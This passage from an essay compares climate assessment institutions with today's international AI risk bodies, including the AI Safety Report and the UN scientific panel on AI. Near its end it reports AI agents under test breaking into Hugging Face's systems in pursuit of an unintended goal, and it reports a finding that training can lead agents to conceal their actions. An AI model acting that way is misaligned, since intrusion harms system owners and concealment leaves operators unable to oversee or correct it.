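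Good's argument does contain a quantity that someone might have tried to estimate. Suppose that each improvement in a machine's ability allows a further improvement r times as large. If the first improvement is g, the total is

G = g + rg + r²g + … = g / (1 − r)

provided that r is less than 1. When r is 0.5, for example, the process fades out after doubling the original gain. When r is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and that is Good's explosion.

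Climate scientists use the same sum. A doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 1.2 °C if nothing else changed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If each degree of warming leads to another 0.6 of a degree, the total is 1.2 / (1 − 0.6), or 3 °C. The Charney panel's range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C corresponds to a feedback of between 0.2 and about 0.73. That is a wide range, but physicists could calculate the effect of water vapour and compare their models with the seasons and with past climates. Nobody in 1965 or in 2009 had a way of estimating r for machines, or even an agreed unit for g. Members of the AAAI panel asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion", which would be the first step towards estimating r.

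In 1979 the experts at Geneva disagreed about the size and timing of the warming, but few doubted that it was plausible. In 2009 the leading AI researchers doubted that a loss of control would happen at all, and an organisation that represented them faithfully would have reported that doubt.

But a standing host can help create the measurements and the agreement it seems to depend on. Money from ICSU's Geophysical Year started the Mauna Loa readings, and the 1985 agreement followed about three years of work by Bolin's group, mostly paid for by UNEP.

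A permanent committee on machine intelligence could have done similar things cheaply. It could have set the same tests every few years, asked the same researchers the same questions about what they expected, and published how the results and answers changed. It could also have found someone to do the research on definitions and verification that the AAAI panel had recommended, which nobody in particular was responsible for after August 2009.

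Later events give this reply some support. Researchers did eventually find a general measure of ability, which is the time skilled people take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete. Using this measure, the second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take people about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Task length had at least tripled in a year, so it was doubling in less than eight months. By July the UN's scientific panel was reporting that the complexity of AI tasks doubled every four to seven months, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). At those rates, it would grow between 3.3-fold and eightfold in a year.

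People could have thought of timing humans at a task before modern AI existed. But a committee that tried it in 1985 or 2009 would have had few systems able to attempt a broad range of tasks, so its curve would have stayed close to zero. The timing also measures only ability, not how dangerous a given level of ability is, so it is more like the carbon dioxide record than the estimate of how much warming a doubling would cause.

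The Stanford study is a more direct test of the reply, since it had a standing committee from 2014. Its first report, in 2016, found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity. Having a permanent host did not produce alarm when most of its experts felt none, and it would be worrying if it had. The study did set a date for the field's next review, and a second report followed in 2021. But by then AI was changing too quickly for a review every five years.

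On balance, the evidence suggests that until about 2012 the lack of international institutions was mainly a symptom of other problems. There was no agreed measure, most experts were sceptical, and no government had a practical need that a joint programme could meet. After that, the lack of institutions probably also contributed to the slow response. Selman dates the change in expert opinion to about 2014, yet governments did not hold an international summit on AI safety until November 2023. After Villach, they took about three years to create the IPCC. A body like WMO would at least have had a scheduled meeting where someone could report that the experts had changed their minds.

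The lack of a specialised organisation did not slow governments much once they wanted an assessment of AI. The public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew their attention to AI, roughly as drought and food shortages had drawn it to climate in the 1970s, and the summit followed within a year. The UN General Assembly decided to create its scientific panel on AI in September 2024 and had a preliminary report 21 months later. For climate, more than three years passed between the 1987 request from WMO's Congress and the IPCC's first report.

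### The assessment bodies of late 2026

Governments asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at their 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had once broken codes. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the British government commissioned it. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

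The main sponsor is therefore one government, Britain's, with wider support. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, which gives technical comments but cannot change the text. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Money and staff depend a good deal on Britain's continued interest, whereas WMO could draw on compulsory contributions from all its members.

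The report reaches governments through a series of AI summits in different countries. India's government showcased the second edition at its summit in February 2026. Ministers attend these summits, but each one depends on a country offering to host, and no rule obliges the ministers to respond to the report. The writers review existing research but don't direct any, and they make no policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. The experts at Geneva in 1979 faced much the same problem over the world's energy supply.

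The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it with 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel does not cover military uses of AI.

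When the General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's AI panel in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's competence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. American officials had themselves proposed the intergovernmental mechanism for climate, but the AI panel lacks the support of the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based.

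The budget of the UN's AI panel is its weakest part. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to find staff "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which the UN must make public. By contrast, WMO's climate programme had its own budget line from its first year. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries at the UN, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies compete for donors and for control of the subject. Governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone, so they asked for help from across the UN. In practice, that office co-ordinates the work, with staff from the UN's telecommunications agency and UNESCO.

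The panel reports to governments regularly, but this leads to discussion more than decision. Its co-chairs may report to the General Assembly up to twice a year. It also presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting that ends with a summary by the Dialogue's co-chairs. States will hear the findings but do not have to adopt a resolution on them, whereas WMO's Congress did adopt one on greenhouse gases in 1987.

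Governments also have less control over the AI panel's text than over the IPCC's. Oweke explains that a plenary of member states decides the IPCC's procedures and approves its summaries, and that an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel has no such plenary. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel's administration, but richer countries firmly opposed this. Limiting government control makes the panel faster and more independent, but it may also make its findings easier for a government to ignore. The US Department of Energy's objection could have led to the Villach report being ignored. Independence from industry is harder to secure, and Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

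The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before the first Dialogue, in Geneva. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, as saying that science cannot guarantee AI "will not cause catastrophic harm" as it becomes more capable.

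A second publication showed the advantage of not needing governments' approval. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel released a brief on the incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's main finding, that three conditions researchers had long warned about occurred together in a real system. The agents had a goal their developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed them to. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents.

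The panel's members were giving governments the argument Wiener had made 66 years earlier, now with a case to support it. They also found that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions, which makes it even harder for an operator to know when to intervene. But the panel is only allowed to analyse existing research, so it cannot plan experiments to fill the gaps, as the Joint Scientific Committee can for climate. Most of the systems it would need to study also belong to private companies.

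The panel's future is also less settled than the World Climate Programme's was. Its next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The members' terms run until February 2029, but the General Assembly may decide at the session that opens in September 2027 whether and how the panel continues.
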